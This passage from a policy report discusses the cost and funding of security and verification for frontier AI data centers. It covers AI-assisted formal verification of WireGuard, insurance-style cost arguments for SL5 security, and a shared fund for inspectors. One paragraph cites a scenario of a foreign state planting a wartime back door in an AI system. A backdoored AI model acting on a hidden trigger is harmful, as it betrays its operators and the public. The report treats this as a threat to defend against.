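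A project called HighVoltage is testing whether AI can verify critical software on a commercial schedule. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the software companies Galois and Math, Inc. will try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a program that encrypts network connections, as it runs in the Linux operating system. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology is funding the project. At the seL4 rate, the work would take almost three person-years. WireGuard is a useful choice for verification between states because a data center's encrypted links depend on this kind of code.

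AI also makes attackers more capable, which raises the security a site needs. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports the US National Academies' finding that society's basic level of cybersecurity has to rise in response. Better proofs may help defenders keep up, but they cannot show that a guard is honest, and cheaper software does not lower the price of steel, power filters or spare AI chips. Hardware and computing time make up almost all of the yearly costs in the table for the gigawatt site. AI is therefore more likely to shorten the development of monitoring devices than to make a secure data center much cheaper to run.

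### Who would pay

Companies are unlikely to pay for all of this on their own. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a back door in an AI system for use in wartime. The back door doesn't affect the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. IAPS agrees that firms underinvest in security, because other companies and the country as a whole bear part of the damage from a breach.

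Companies gain something from the added security even without a treaty. Suppose that a 5 percent premium on the gigawatt site, or $425 million a year, lowers the yearly chance that a spy steals the company's best model by ten percentage points. The premium pays for itself if the theft would cost the company more than $4.25 billion. Retraining a frontier model costs only hundreds of millions, so the premium is worthwhile only if the company expects that it would also lose customers or its technical lead. Such losses become more plausible as companies use their best models to do AI research. The SL5 Task Force expects this internal work to account for a growing share of a model's value, and regards a company close to automating AI research as a primary user of SL5.

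IAPS points out that a recognized standard would also let a company show investors, insurers and customers that it is secure. A government could add to these benefits by buying only from secure sites. Thiergart suggests offering secure companies cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. On a yearly electricity bill of $590 million, a 20 percent discount would save $118 million, enough to cover a 1 percent premium but not a 5 percent one. Faster permits might be worth more, because a month's delay costs far more than a month's electricity.

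The integrity of verification depends on who funds it as well as on how much funding it gets. The nonprofit METR investigated a hacking incident using $400,000 worth of AI tokens that OpenAI had paid for, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). California has passed a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028, which could create paying work for such organizations. But in verification between countries, the Prover could easily obstruct an inspectorate that depended on it for money or computing power.

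Two states could instead each pay to protect their own data centers and use a common fund to finance the inspectors, the neutral site and the trusted machines. If each site contributed 0.1 percent of its yearly cost, the fund would receive $8.5 million a year per gigawatt of data center capacity, and 20 gigawatts would roughly match the IAEA's safeguards budget. The state with more computing power would pay more and also have more sites to be inspected. The fund would need to hold at least a year's contributions in advance so that neither state could stop the checks by withholding its share.
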